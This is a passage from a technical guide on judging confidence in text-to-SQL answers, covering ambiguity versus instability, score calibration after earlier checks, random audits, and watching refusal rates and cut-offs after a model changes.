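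Low agreement can mislead too, because it can come from an ambiguous question or an unstable model, and these call for different responses. "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to age now or age at diagnosis, so even a stable model might return different numbers. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) have the model write several interpretations of a question, then several queries for each. If the interpretations differ but each one gives consistent results, the system should ask the user. If the results vary within a single interpretation, the model is unstable and a person should review the query. The quarter of their clinical questions that scored high on both ambiguity and instability contained 51 percent of the errors.

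Earlier checks also make a score less useful. Queries with invented columns or impossible joins are easy to score low, so a score tested on raw output looks impressive. Once other checks have removed those queries, the remaining errors look much like right answers. QueryProof's first formula, for example, gave nearly every answer the same score. Similarly, Venkat and Anjali's original score caught every made-up table and bad join they planted in right answers, but only 44 percent of the model's own mistakes. A builder should therefore fit the score and choose the cut-off using answers that have passed every other check.

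### Watching the cut-off after launch

A random audit will show that a cut-off has stopped working, but complaints won't. Each month, an analyst can pick 100 of the system's answers at random and work out each one from the question before looking at the system's query. If 5 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2 and 11 percent. A rise to 12 the next month could still be chance, so the analyst should check a larger sample before anyone moves the cut-off. The analyst should also check some withheld answers, because otherwise nobody will learn how many were right.

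Operators can check the refusal rate every day because measuring it requires no labelling. A sudden rise suggests that users have started asking something new or that a table has changed. A fall matters just as much, because after a model upgrade the five queries may agree more often without being right more often, and the old cut-off will then let more errors through.

The refusal rate can stay steady even when answers are wrong, because an outdated definition, like the shop's old filter for cancelled orders, leaves all five queries in agreement. Whenever a table, definition, prompt or model changes, the owner should therefore update the gold queries, rerun the labelled questions and choose the cut-off again. The owner should also rerun the questions on a schedule, because a company that hosts a model may change it without telling its customers.
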